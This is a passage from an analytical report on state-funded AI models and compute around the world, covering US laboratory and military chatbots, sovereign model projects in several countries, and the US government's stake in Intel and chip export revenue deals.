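Argonne's AuroraGPT is the national laboratories' best-known attempt at a language model. Intel and Argonne announced the project in 2023 with the aim of training a trillion-weight model on general text, computer code and scientific data. The version that Argonne's researchers have described in most detail has 7 billion weights and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the training took about 8.4 × 10²² calculations, roughly one seventy-fifth of what the Swiss used for Apertus.

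| Model | Laboratory | Subject | Largest size (weights) | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSLMs (2022) | Argonne and partners | Genomes | 25 billion | 110 million gene sequences, then coronavirus genomes |
| FORGE (2023) | Oak Ridge | Scientific text | 26 billion | 257 billion tokens from over 200 million articles |
| AuroraGPT (from 2023) | Argonne | General and scientific text | 7 billion | About 2 trillion tokens |
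| ORBIT (2024) | Oak Ridge | Climate and weather | 113 billion | Climate simulations, on up to 49,152 processors |
| AERIS (2025) | Argonne | Weather | 80 billion | Decades of past weather, on about 10,000 of Aurora's nodes |

Some of these sizes can be misleading, because researchers often run the largest version of a model only long enough to measure how fast the supercomputer can train it, and get their scientific results from a smaller one. Oak Ridge ran such a test with a trillion-weight language model on about 3,000 of Frontier's processors. Lockwood had these tests in mind when he asked for a model that a laboratory had fully trained.

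The models' scientific results are better than their sizes suggest. Argonne reported that AERIS beat the European weather centre's standard set of forecasts and stayed stable when predicting up to 90 days ahead. Because a weather model only has to predict the weather, it can do so very well with a small fraction of a frontier model's training. But it could not replace ChatGPT or Claude if a company withdrew its service.

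The closest the United States has come to a publicly funded general model is a project outside the government's laboratories. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation promised $75 million, and Nvidia another $77 million, to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, to build open models for science over five years. The institute already makes OLMo, a family of language models, and publishes the training data as well as the weights. Anyone, including the government, will be able to use whatever the institute releases.

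### Chatbots for the military and the intelligence agencies

In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network. Staff could use it to draft documents, summarise them and write code without sending anything to an outside company. The laboratory ran publicly available models on government systems and did not train one for the chatbot. It released NIPRGPT partly to learn how staff would use such a tool before the Air Force bought one.

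In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks over concerns about cybersecurity and data handling. The Air Force retired it at the end of that year, just after the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini. NIPRGPT had always been an experiment, and by then the military had approved commercial products that did the same job with stronger models.

The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center started its own chatbot, CamoGPT, in 2024. It also ran open-weight models and had about 4,000 users in early 2025. One Army command used it to search training material for references to diversity programmes, which Trump had ordered the military to end. The Army was also paying for a commercial service during this period, Ask Sage, which let staff choose among many companies' models. By July 2026, GenAI.mil had more than 400 times as many users as CamoGPT had in early 2025.

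Both chatbots gave the military control of its data and let it change models whenever it liked. But a small government team had to keep the service running, add features and test each new model, while companies did the same with far more staff. This difference in staffing probably mattered as much as the quality of the models.

The CIA's best-known system, Osiris, summarises news and other unclassified material for analysts and answers their questions about it. Thousands of people across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it by 2024. The CIA built the application, but its then technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, told the Associated Press that it used several companies' models, which he would not name. That year, Microsoft also set up a copy of GPT-4 for the agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet. The systems the agencies have discussed publicly run on commercial models, though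 the agencies may have trained their own in secret.

### Start-ups with military models

Some start-ups think commercial models are a poor fit for war. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* describes Smack Technologies, which has raised $32 million to build a "frontier lab for national security". That would pay for about seven hours of the $40-billion lab, so "frontier" can't refer to general ability. Andrew Markoff, a co-founder and former Marine, says models like Claude cannot plan which munitions and sensors are needed where and when in an operation with hundreds of moving parts. Smack trains its models on military data and on the experience of people who have run such operations.

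Other firms care more about where a model runs. The leading models need a data centre, and an enemy can cut the connection or bomb the building. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon limits its models to the cloud, and the company presents this as a safeguard because it keeps them out of weapons. Sherman Williams, an investor in military start-ups, accepts that no start-up will beat the big companies on reasoning tests. But he thinks a model 85% as capable that works on a poor battlefield network is better than GPT-5 "in a data center you can't reach".

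The point about connections is hard to dispute. The claim that commercial models cannot plan operations is weaker, because it comes from people selling an alternative and Defense One reports no test results. The claim may also become outdated, because general models have improved quickly at planning and at using other software for calculations.

According to Williams, these firms mostly adapt open-source models. Scale AI did this in 2024 with Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 for military users. While the Pentagon was cutting off Anthropic, the Army announced Project Aria to develop and deploy models for soldiers' everyday problems. When the Pentagon buys an adapted open model, it depends on the start-up for the adaptation, but another firm could adapt the same base model.

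### The proposed national AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory under the Commerce Department. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, a type of laboratory that an outside organisation runs for a government agency. The California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory this way.

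The laboratory would test frontier models rather than train them. Its staff would develop better ways to measure what models can do, look for security flaws in American and foreign models, help write international standards, and advise on which models or chips need export controls. The Federation points out that training an industry-scale model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but researchers can learn a great deal by experimenting on existing models. The researchers might train small models from scratch for some experiments.

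The Federation says a prototype with dozens of staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Its example of the full version is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

The Federation's main reason for wanting an outside operator is hiring. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. But a budget of $130 million for 700 people is about $186,000 each, which has to cover computers and buildings as well as pay. The laboratory could therefore hire faster than the civil service but could not pay much more. The Federation is counting on researchers who would accept less money for the freedom to choose their problems and publish the results, and it notes that many in industry have been looking for university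 posts for that reason.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body in the Commerce Department, already tests models. The Federation would expand it and have it oversee the new laboratory, which could take about 18 months to set up. The laboratory would give the government more people who understand frontier models and can check what companies say about them. It would still need the companies' cooperation to examine a model before release, unless Congress gave it the right.

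## State-funded models in other countries

US government laboratories leave general-purpose models to companies. Several other governments have funded such models domestically. Some wanted frontier capability, while others wanted a model that handles their own languages well or one that a foreign supplier could not withdraw.

The scores in the table come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. The company keeps making the index harder, so scores from different months are not comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, but 50 on the version of the index released in September.

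| Model | Country | Month | Score | Best private model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | April 2026 | 7.7 | 60 | 54 |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | August 2026 | 47 | 61 | 60 |
| Solar Open2 (Upstage) | South Korea | August 2026 | 37 | 61 | 60 |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | South Korea | August 2026 | 35 | 61 | 60 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | South Korea | August 2026 | 31 | 61 | 60 |
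| K2 Horizon | UAE | September 2026 | 31 | 53 | Above 42 |

### Switzerland's public research model

Two public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, made the Apertus models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The centre's Alps computer cost about 100 million Swiss francs and also serves researchers in many other fields. In September 2025 the team released two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Renting the chips to train the larger one would have cost about $12 million.

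*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes strict rules for the model's training data. The team used only openly available text and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if they did so after the text was collected. About 40% of the data was in languages other than English. The team published its methods as well as the weights so that others could check them. However, AIAL's *Apertus v1.5*, an outside assessment of the newer version's training-data summary, gives the summary a C for transparency, partly because it doesn't explain how the team used its own crawlers.

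The first version of Apertus scored 7.7, according to CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct*. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60 and the best open-weight models scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Apertus was far behind, but Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The project aimed to build a trustworthy model that Swiss institutions could inspect and run themselves. The new version can also process images and sound, and the team says it reasons better.

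The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a company. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs it in the newsroom to prepare a daily newsletter and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. A weak model can do such work, although a stronger open-weight model on the same machines would probably do it better. Switzerland has gained a team that can train the next version without anyone's permission, as long as it can still buy Nvidia's chips.

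### Abu Dhabi's two institutes

Abu Dhabi pays for two families of models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, makes Falcon. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion weights and went to the top of a well-known ranking of downloadable models. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. This took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the rule of thumb given earlier. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek used slightly fewer to train V3, a much better model. The field had learned a lot in between, but Falcon shows that a state can pay for a large training run and still lose its lead within months.

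In 2024 the government council that oversees the institute pledged $300 million to a foundation for Falcon. The models have become smaller since then, and the largest in the Falcon-H1 series from 2025 has 34 billion parameters. The institute has also made Arabic versions. It seems to have shifted its aim from frontier models to efficient models and language coverage.

The other family comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which set up an Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025 with offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The institute and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 released K2 Think that September. The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system* (2025) reported the university's claim that the 32-billion-weight model matched much larger ones in mathematics and science. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that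 its training data had included some of the test problems. K2 Think was also not very independent, because the institute had built it on a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-weight model from January 2026, used the institute's own base model, which MBZUAI (2026) called a milestone for the country's technological sovereignty.

On 3 September 2026 the institute released K2 Horizon, a set of six models. The largest has 375 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. MBZUAI (2026) described all six as fully open, with code and training data, though IFM's model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, lists some of this as still to come. In the card, IFM calls the largest model competitive with closed frontier models, but the closed models it was compared with were GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI and Anthropic both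 had stronger ones. K2 Horizon came fairly close to those three on office work and programming, but scored 8.6% on a test of research-level physics, where all three scored at least 16.9%.

Artificial Analysis independently scored K2 Horizon at 31 on its index (*Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*), well above the median of 18 for open-weight models of similar size. The best private models scored 53 in September, and the leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, scored above 42. The real gap could be smaller, because K2 Horizon's score may come from a later and harder version of the index.

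MBZUAI's announcement doesn't mention the budget, the number of chips or any organisation that uses the model. It does say the university is training 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents, which could create demand at home. The stated aims are openness and independence, and the university's president, Eric Xing, described the UAE as "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it". Besides building its own AI, Abu Dhabi owns shares in American AI companies through its investment funds.

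### South Korea's contest among companies

In June 2025 the South Korean government announced a contest to build a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. According to *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), teams receive chips, data and money for hiring, judges assess them about every six months, and the weakest are eliminated. Fifteen teams applied, and in August 2025 the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage.

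For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams to use. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams shared. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. The total public budget is about $350 million, less than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai were each spending per year by 2025.

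NC AI came last in the first round, and the government also disqualified Naver, one of the country's strongest AI companies, for using encoders from Alibaba's Qwen. Encoders are separate networks that turn images and sound into a form the language model can process. Naver said it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. The rules were unclear when the teams submitted their models, and officials decided only afterwards that teams could copy foreign designs but had to train every component themselves. This makes sense if the aim is independence, but it removed a strong competitor from the contest. The start-up Motif Technologies took the vacant place.

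Motif was eliminated in the second round despite having the highest score on the Intelligence Index, 47. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, experts' assessments for 35 and users' for 25 (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry thought Motif's model was less usable and less applicable than the others. SK Telecom had already put its model into large commercial services, and Upstage was connecting its model to the internet portal Daum. Motif asked to see the detailed scores and criteria (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*), but it did not get back into the contest.

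Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation when the ministry asked about suspicions that teams had tuned their models to the tests, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. Motif's elimination is therefore easy to defend if the government wanted models that Korean companies would use, but hard if it wanted to reach 95% of the frontier.

None of the teams reached that target. Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic scored 61 around the start of August, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, so 95% would have been 58. Motif reached 77% of the leading score, and Upstage, the best of the three remaining teams, reached 61%. Open-weight models were much closer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 a score of 60. Qwen 3.8 27B, a free model small enough to run on a good laptop, scored 52 that month, according to Willison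 (2026) in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. If Korea had wanted only capability, it could have got a better model by downloading Qwen than by running the contest.

Each remaining team now gets chips worth about 40 billion won ($30 million) for six months, apparently around 1,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that by late September officials were reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation. They decided to continue the contest, with two finalists expected in February 2027, and to start the separate 4.7-trillion-won frontier project alongside it. The finalists can join the frontier project or adapt their models to particular industries.

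Nam reports that the teams had told the ministry they would have to pool resources to compete at the frontier. Of the 4.7 trillion won, 800 billion would buy training data and 3.9 trillion would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. That is about $290,000 per chip, so it presumably also covers servers, networking and running costs. Even if each chip did the work of ten H100s, the project would have only a sixth of the 600,000 H100 equivalents that a lab needed to match Anthropic's research at the end of 2025. That might be enough to compete with the Chinese open models, which is the project's stated goal.

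Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that running both projects is worthwhile, because companies and agencies will use the frontier model if there is one. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that the first project had also originally aimed at a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Choi wants the government to say what it hopes to achieve and by when. South Korea could at least get more chips. Nvidia confirmed in November that it still plans to supply the country with up to 260,000, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026), although most are for companies.

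### Subsidised compute in India and Japan

India's government subsidises chip rental for developers through the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 and which has a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. Private data-centre companies rent out chips at agreed rates, and the mission pays up to 40% of the cost. By late 2025, about 38,000 chips were available this way to start-ups, universities and public bodies.

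Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, has been the main beneficiary among model developers. The mission chose it in April 2025 to build a sovereign model and allotted it 4,096 H100 chips for six months, with a subsidy of nearly 1 billion rupees (about $11 million). If Sarvam used all the chips the whole time, it had almost 18 million chip-hours, more than six times what DeepSeek needed for V3. In February 2026 it presented two models that it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and it later published their weights. In Sarvam's own comparison, the larger model beat DeepSeek's R1, then about a year old, on many tests.

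The aims were independence and language coverage. India has 22 officially recognised languages, and many people find it easier to speak to a computer than to type. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier Sarvam model for the main Indian languages as a local model that serves its users better than a generic one. The authority that runs Aadhaar, India's identity system, agreed in 2025 to use Sarvam's software for spoken conversations with residents. The state has paid little, but Sarvam owns the technology and decides what to build next.

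Japan has a similar scheme, GENIAC, through which the economy ministry has subsidised compute for companies such as Preferred Networks since 2024. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government would put about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) over five years into a larger project, in which SoftBank, Preferred Networks and other firms would build a model with a trillion weights. SoftBank has also invested heavily in OpenAI, but because SoftBank is a private company, its shares give the Japanese government no say in what OpenAI does.

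### Singapore's adapted models

Singapore had the narrowest aim. AI Singapore, a national research programme, started building its SEA-LION models because the leading models were poor at languages such as Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Filipino. In December 2023 the government announced S$70 million ($52 million) over two years for language models, including separate ones for speech. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. It built later versions by adapting companies' open-weight models, including Qwen since late 2025, and the chip time for the largest cost only about $150,000.

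The Indonesian technology group GoTo used SEA-LION as a basis for Sahabat-AI, its family of models for Indonesian languages. SEA-LION has done well on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, but AI Singapore both develops the model and runs the tests. The Intelligence Index mostly covers professional work, programming and science, so it could not confirm those results.

Singapore still depends on companies to publish good weights, and Kan and colleagues point out that licences are becoming stricter. For example, any business that earns more than $20 million a year from offering models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI to offer Kimi K3. Singapore can reduce this risk by switching suppliers, as it has done, and its officials seem more relaxed than American ones about using a Chinese model.

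### Europe's gigafactories and the case for a joint lab

The European Union is putting most of its AI money into computers. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each for training very large models. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). That is a little over €4 billion each, and private investors are supposed to provide most of the money.

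If all seven gigafactories reach the original size, Europe will have 700,000 more chips. That is more than a lab needed to match Anthropic's research at the end of 2025, but many companies and universities will share the chips across seven sites, and the leading labs will have grown by then. The gigafactories also don't include a team to train a frontier model. The Commission's Frontier AI Initiative aims to bring European developers together, and in 2026 the Commission offered time on public supercomputers to a team that would train an open model with at least 400 billion weights. Neither the initiative nor the offer would create a lab with the staff and budget of Anthropic or OpenAI.

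Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, calls other countries' state-funded model projects badly underfunded and describes what a serious attempt would involve. He wrote the essay in June, just after US restrictions cut off foreign users of Fable 5. He argues that if the best models bring a decisive military and economic advantage and the United States is too erratic to rely on, a country needs its own frontier model at almost any cost. He has doubts about both premises. He expects some readers to take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea could never work.

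No middle-sized country could on its own pay for such a lab or withstand American pressure, so Leicht proposes a coalition of democracies. The EU, Canada and Australia would start it. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have much to offer, but he thinks they depend too heavily on American security guarantees to be reliable members. Washington could also tempt any one member to leave by offering data centres or an exemption from export controls. To prevent this, members would irrevocably commit most of their money and other resources at the start.

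He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. More than half of that would pay for around 3 million Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them. Another $25 billion would buy the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere. But new leaders would run the lab, because the best researchers would not join firms they think have already lost. The lab would work like a private company. Governments would own the shares, as they once did with the aircraft maker Airbus, and each would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with it.

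The plan would cost $125 billion a year, or about 0.5% of the founding members' combined GDP, slightly above the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. That is three times the $40 billion a year that matching Anthropic would have cost in autumn 2026. Much of the difference comes from buying chips and building data centres instead of renting them, and from planning for what the leading labs will have in four years. Even $500 billion may be too little, since Anthropic's spending commitments alone are already larger. The plan's budget and its account of how labs work are realistic, but its political assumptions are much less plausible. South Korea and Japan are already spending on national projects, and European leaders have so far agreed only on computers that each country can host, which is much easier than agreeing on one lab.

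### China's state laboratories

China has had state-backed AI laboratories for years, but its best models come from companies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which the science ministry and the city government helped to set up in 2018, was at first ahead of most Chinese companies. Its WuDao 2.0, released in June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, although only a fraction of them were active at once. Tang Jie, who led the project, co-founded Z.ai, which now makes the GLM models. Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, later founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. BAAI has since become better known for search models and for software that lets developers use many kinds of Chinese chip.

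Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has worked more directly toward independence from foreign hardware. In April 2021 it and Huawei presented PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model with up to 200 billion weights, trained on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The laboratory followed it with another 200-billion-weight model, Peng Cheng Mind, in 2023.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most active of the three in large models today. It makes the general-purpose InternLM series and, more recently, models for science. Intern-S1, released in July 2025 and built on Alibaba's Qwen3, has 241 billion parameters and can interpret molecular structures and earthquake signals as well as text. A version with a trillion parameters came out in February 2026. Like the American national laboratories, the Shanghai laboratory concentrates on science and relies on a company for much of its models' general ability. Unlike them,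 it can download and alter the company's model.

Public documents give little idea of what these laboratories spend. The leading open-weight models that Artificial Analysis named in September 2026 came from Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, not from state laboratories. By December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The companies have paying customers and, unlike the laboratories, can offer researchers shares. Beijing can already steer the companies, so it has little reason to build a state-run rival.

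## Government shareholdings in chip firms

Switzerland, South Korea and India all train their public models on chips from the American company Nvidia, which relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. A government that owned part of a chip company might hope for a safer supply of chips. In August 2025 the United States took a stake in Intel, which designs processors and runs its own factories, and has since arranged smaller stakes in other hardware firms. The government has a large paper profit on its Intel shares, but owning them has not brought it closer to training a model.

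### The Intel deal

The government paid for its shares with money it had already promised to Intel. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, the Biden administration had awarded Intel about $7.9 billion, of which Intel had received $2.2 billion. Intel also expected $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme in which it makes chips for the military in protected facilities. According to Fortune (2025), President Trump told reporters he had said to Intel, "I think you should pay us 10% of your company".

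Intel reported the terms of the deal to the stock market regulator in its *Form 8-K* (2025). The Commerce Department agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion of factory grants early, and the Secure Enclave money as Intel carried out the work. In return, the department would get up to 433.3 million new shares, equal to 9.9% of Intel's shares at the time. The payments total $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, about 17% below the market price of $24.80.

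When the deal closed on 27 August, Intel issued 274.6 million shares to the department and put the remaining 158.7 million in escrow (Intel, 2025). The department gets one escrowed share for every $20 of Secure Enclave money it pays. If it never pays the full amount, for whatever reason, it still gets half of the shares left in escrow for free, and Intel cancels the rest.

At the end of June 2026, 143 million shares were still in escrow, according to Intel's second-quarter accounts. The government had therefore received about 290 million shares for about $6 billion. Intel had issued new shares to other investors, including Nvidia, so the government owned about 5.8% of the company. It would own about 8.4% if it received the shares in escrow.

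The shares give the government little say over Intel. It has no seat on the board and no right to inside information. The shares do carry votes, although OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had described them as non-voting a few days before the deal. The government must normally vote as the board recommends, but it may vote freely on any proposal that would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to keep, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. That last exception could cover many proposals, such as a plan to sell factories to a foreign buyer. Still, with 6% to 8% of the votes, the government can block a proposal only if many other shareholders also oppose it.

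The deal also includes warrants that would let the government buy another 240.5 million shares at a fixed price of $20 each. The government can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and for outside customers, falls below 51% within five years. If Intel gave up its majority, the warrants would be worth about $1.2 billion at the share price on the day of the deal, or about $9.5 billion at the price in early December 2026, and Intel's other shareholders would bear the cost. The warrants are the nearest thing to control in the agreement, and they only discourage Intel from giving up its majority of the foundry business. Intel does not expect them ever to become usable.

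The government also gave up some rights it had under the earlier grants. BetaNews reported that the new agreement removed the claw-back terms, which let officials recover money under certain conditions, and the government's share of profits.

### The value of the stake

Intel's shares traded at $59.68 on 2 December 2026, according to *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High* (Moadel, 2026). At that price, all 433.3 million shares would be worth $25.9 billion, almost three times the $8.9 billion. The 290 million that the government had received by June would be worth $17.3 billion.

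These values change quickly. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, calculates that the government's full stake in Intel was worth about $61 billion on 22 June and about $24 billion on 6 November. Intel's shares fell 29% on 30 October, the day after the company gave its fourth-quarter forecast.

The rise in Intel's share price earlier in the year led the company to report a net loss of $11 billion in the second quarter, despite an operating profit of $1.8 billion. Most of the difference came from the shares in escrow, which Intel had promised to hand over for $20 each. By the end of June the market price was more than $100, so Intel recorded a non-cash loss of $12.5 billion on the promise.

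If the government received all its shares and sold them at the December price, its $17 billion gain would fund the $40-billion-a-year frontier lab for about five months. Since late August 2026, it has been free to sell the shares it holds, but only through offerings in which banks spread the shares among many investors. The proceeds would normally go to the Treasury, and Congress would have to vote to spend them on AI.

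### Stakes in lithography and quantum firms

In August 2025 Lutnick also considered asking for shares in other companies with CHIPS Act grants, including TSMC and South Korea's Samsung. Officials soon indicated that they would not seek shares in companies that were increasing their US investments. The Commerce Department has since used CHIPS Act money to seek stakes in smaller or more experimental ventures.

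| Date | Company | Business | Public money | Government's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Intel | Processors and chip factories | $8.9 billion | Up to 433.3 million shares, plus warrants |
| December 2025 | xLight | Lasers for lithography | Up to $150 million | A stake of undisclosed size |
| May 2026 | IBM | A new factory for quantum chips | $1 billion | Minority stake |
| May 2026 | GlobalFoundries | Manufacturing for quantum firms | $375 million | Minority stake |
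| May 2026 | Atom Computing, D-Wave, Infleqtion, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and Rigetti | Quantum computers | Up to $100 million each | Minority stakes |
| May 2026 | Diraq | Quantum computers | Up to $38 million | Minority stake |

Apart from Intel's, these deals began as letters of intent, which set out the main terms but do not bind either side.

xLight is the most relevant of them to AI. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind that the most advanced chips need. xLight wants to build a more powerful light source for those machines. If it succeeds, factories could produce chips faster, but ASML would still make the rest of the machine.

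Quantum computers may eventually help with problems in chemistry and codebreaking, but nobody can train a large language model on one today. Stakes in quantum computing firms therefore don't help a government that wants its own model in the next few years.

### The cut of Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China

In the same month as the Intel deal, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in exchange for export licences. The licences covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which the companies had made less powerful to comply with earlier export rules. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could also sell its stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a 25% cut.

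Press reports often mention these payments together with the Intel stake, but the payments are much closer to a tax and do not make the government an owner. If Nvidia sold $1 billion worth of H200s in China, the government would collect $250 million but get no shares, no vote and no part of Nvidia's profits elsewhere. The payments would stop when the sales stopped.

The 15% deal is legally weak because it resembles a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids, and because the export control law of 2018 does not let officials charge for licence applications. When Deccan Herald covered the deal in August 2025, the Commerce Department had not answered questions about how it would collect the money or where the money would go. In January 2026 the administration put the 25% charge on a firmer legal basis by making it an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the government charges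 the tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

The sums have been smaller than the announcements implied, partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and a 15% share of that is $7.5 million. The arrangement also gives Washington a financial reason to let Chinese labs, the closest foreign competitors to American ones, buy better chips.

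### From Intel's shares to a government data centre

The Intel stake would help the government build a model only if it led to working AI chips in a government data centre. The government would need enough influence over Intel to claim some of the company's factory output, and the factories would have to make suitable AI chips.

The agreement gives the government too little say for that. The government has other influence over Intel as a customer and a regulator, but it had that influence before it owned any shares.

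A shareholder also has no claim on a company's products, however many shares it owns. Customers get a claim by signing contracts and paying. By June 2026 Intel held $1.2 billion in long-term deposits from customers that wanted to secure future supplies. The US military also gets its Intel chips through a contract, Secure Enclave, which it would still have if the government sold every share. Such a claim is worth more now because Intel cannot meet demand. Moadel reports that Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, expects the stock of server chips to be almost gone by the first quarter of 2027 and new capacity to arrive only late that year. To get more chips, the government would have to pay to reserve them like other customers, or use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first.

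Intel's factories also make few of the chips that AI labs need most. Training a frontier model takes accelerators, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design the leading ones, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. TSMC even makes Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator and the main computing parts of the Intel chips in Argonne's Aurora supercomputer.

Intel wants to make chips for other designers, but so far it does little of this. Its foundry business had revenue of $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but only $293 million came from outside customers. The $293 million seems to include $181 million from Altera, a chip company that Intel owned outright until September 2025 and still owns 49% of. Without Altera, outside customers provided about 2% of the foundry's revenue. Foundry revenue rose to $6.7 billion in the third quarter, but Xinhua's *Intel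 Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) notes that this also includes sales to other parts of Intel.

Intel's factories may gain larger customers. Apple and Tesla were showing interest by May, according to Bloomberg's *Intel CEO Who Won Over Trump and Musk Now Needs a Breakthrough* (2026). Intel is already earning more from AI in other ways. A data centre full of accelerators needs ordinary processors to manage the work, and Intel's revenue from data centres and AI rose 78% in a year, to $7.3 billion in the third quarter. Its custom chip business grew from a rate of $200 million a year in March 2025, when Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive, to more than $5 billion, according to Moadel. These products would be useful to a government lab but would not replace accelerators.

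A large factory starts more than 15,000 wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, in a month. About 60 chips the size of Nvidia's H100 fit on one wafer. If two-thirds of them work, 15,000 wafers would yield 600,000 chips, roughly what a lab needed to match Anthropic's research capacity at the end of 2025. The government would be short of other things: a competitive design, the high-speed memory that sits beside each chip, the specialised packaging that joins the two, and the software that programmers use. Intel can do the packaging, but it buys the memory from others and has never had an AI chip that many labs wanted.

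Selling the shares might therefore help a government lab more than keeping them. The H100 cost roughly $25,000 to $30,000 when new, so $17.3 billion would have bought 580,000 to 690,000 of them. The lab would still need servers, buildings and electricity.

### Holdings in Taiwan, China, Japan and the Gulf

Intel is behind in AI chips, so its case alone doesn't show whether a stake in a stronger company would help. Taiwan provides a better test. Its government helped found TSMC in 1987 and put up almost half the money. The state's National Development Fund still owns about 6% of TSMC and has a representative on the board, while Washington has no seat on Intel's board.

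Taiwan's government nevertheless buys its AI chips. TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs and ships them to those customers, so Taiwan's national computing centre had to buy about 1,700 H200s from Nvidia for a recent supercomputer. The government's stake in TSMC has not given Taiwan a frontier model either. The government funds a language model called TAIDE, but its developers started from Meta's Llama models and later used Google's Gemma, as Singapore's developers did.

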